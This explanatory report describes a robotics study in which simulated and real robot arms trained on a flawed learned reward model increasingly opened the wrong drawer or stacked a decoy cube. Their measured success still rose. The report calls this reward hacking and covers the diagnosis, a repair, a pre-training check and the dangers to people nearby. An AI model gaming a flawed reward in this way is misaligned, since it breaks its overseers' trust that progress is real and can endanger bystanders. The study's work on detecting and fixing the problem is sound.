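Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy, which had never received a reward, opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of runs and the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. They then trained copies of it with PPO for 5,040 attempts each. Some copies received as their reward the score from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of a run. Others received the score from RoboReward-8B or the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

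| Training reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five policies trained on Robometer improved at the task but opened the wrong drawer more often. Every row has the same task, starting policy and training algorithm, so the difference came from the reward.

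The explanation is the same as in the invented example. Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all its runs was 0.32. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so opening either the right drawer or the wrong one scored well above average. Reweighting the starting policy's runs with the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points.

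Engineers usually run two checks before trusting a reward model, and Robometer passed both. The first is whether it can tell successes from failures. Given one of each at random, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer one, this fell to 54 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. But only 72 of the starting policy's 424 failures were of that kind. For the other 352, the figure was 91 per cent, and the overall result is the weighted average:

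(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.850.

The second check is whether the robot gets better at the task during training, and it did.

Robometer seems to recognise the kind of task but not the object. When the researchers changed the instruction to opening the top drawer and rescored the same images, runs that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher, 0.75 against 0.60. When they changed it to picking up a cup, every kind of run scored close to 0.01.

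Stronger training can eliminate success, as it would in the invented example if the two scores were swapped. In another version of the drawer experiment, the policy's network stayed fixed and training only chose among 24 starting points for its movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues also made a prediction for a second task, since a prediction is more convincing than an explanation found afterwards. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The effect of training therefore depended on whether the decoy's stacks scored higher than the target's. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions,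 whichever cube was there. They predicted that training would increase decoy stacks when a similar-looking red decoy occupied that position, but not in two other arrangements.

Decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of runs in the arrangement they had flagged, and fell from 18 per cent to 0 in the other two. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks even in the flagged arrangement.

These results can be explained without assuming that the robot wants a high score, even though the term "reward hacking" suggests that it does. The policy never receives the score as an input. When the researchers swapped the red cubes so that the target was in the favoured position, training on Robometer raised success to 88 per cent. They trained separate policies for the two arrangements, but both seem to have learned to take the cube from the same place, which looks like pursuit of the target in one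 arrangement and of the decoy in the other.

The drawer fault also appeared on a real arm. The researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies without further training, for 120 trials per row.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer with the repair | 18.3% | 10.8% |

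The second and third rows differ by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the simulation.

The repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated run, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer as it was at the start, and the average score of such runs falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on these scores raised success in the simulated drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In the flagged stacking arrangement, it eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent.

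Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre, reduced successful drawer runs from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule withheld reward from nearly all of them.

The repair needs a simulator that can put objects back, and it removes only the credit for moving the wrong object. Luo and colleagues also propose a more general check, in which engineers run the starting policy a few hundred times before training, label the outcomes and see whether wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they could replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training.

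### What each kind of fault means for people nearby

A clone can inherit a fault from its demonstrators. The demonstrators put the decoy on the block in half of the stacking clone's 48 demonstrations. The clone then stacked the decoy about as often as the target in the flagged arrangement, so it was working properly by the standard of cloning. People who share a room with such a robot can learn what to expect by watching the demonstrations, and engineers can remove the bad ones.

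Faults from compounding error are harder to foresee, because nobody can list in advance the movements a robot might make once it has drifted from its demonstrations. Limiting the arm's speed and force and keeping people at some distance from it protects them even when nobody can predict the specific mistake.

A flawed reward can make a fault common, whether the fault came from cloning or reward training. The drawer clone already opened the wrong drawer occasionally, and reward training nearly tripled the rate on the real arm. Someone reaching into the upper drawer would have been in more danger after training than before, even though the robot's success rate had improved. The movement would not look like a malfunction, because the robot was trained to open drawers. More training on the same reward makes the problem worse, whereas training on a demonstrator's corrections tends to reduce a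 clone's errors.

A reward can also raise the risk if it doesn't account for people nearby. Amin and colleagues' reward subtracts a penalty for every step, so faster attempts score higher. If the fastest movements pass close to a worker's hands, and the people who mark the attempts don't count that as a failure, training will favour those movements. Suppose a clone passes that close in one run in a thousand, and those runs score 0.8 while the rest score 0.4. By the formula, close passes rise to 0.7 per cent of runs at β = 0.2 and to 75 per cent at β = 0.05. Staying near the clone therefore gives some protection, but the amount depends on β, which engineers normally choose for performance.

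Schroeder and colleagues warn that even their improved reward model does not replace safety mechanisms, and that physical robots need external constraints, monitoring and validation. For example, a speed limit enforced outside the policy still holds if training has favoured faster movements. Engineers could also adapt Luo and colleagues' check to cover safety around people. Before training begins, they could label close passes to people as a separate outcome and see whether those passes score above average.
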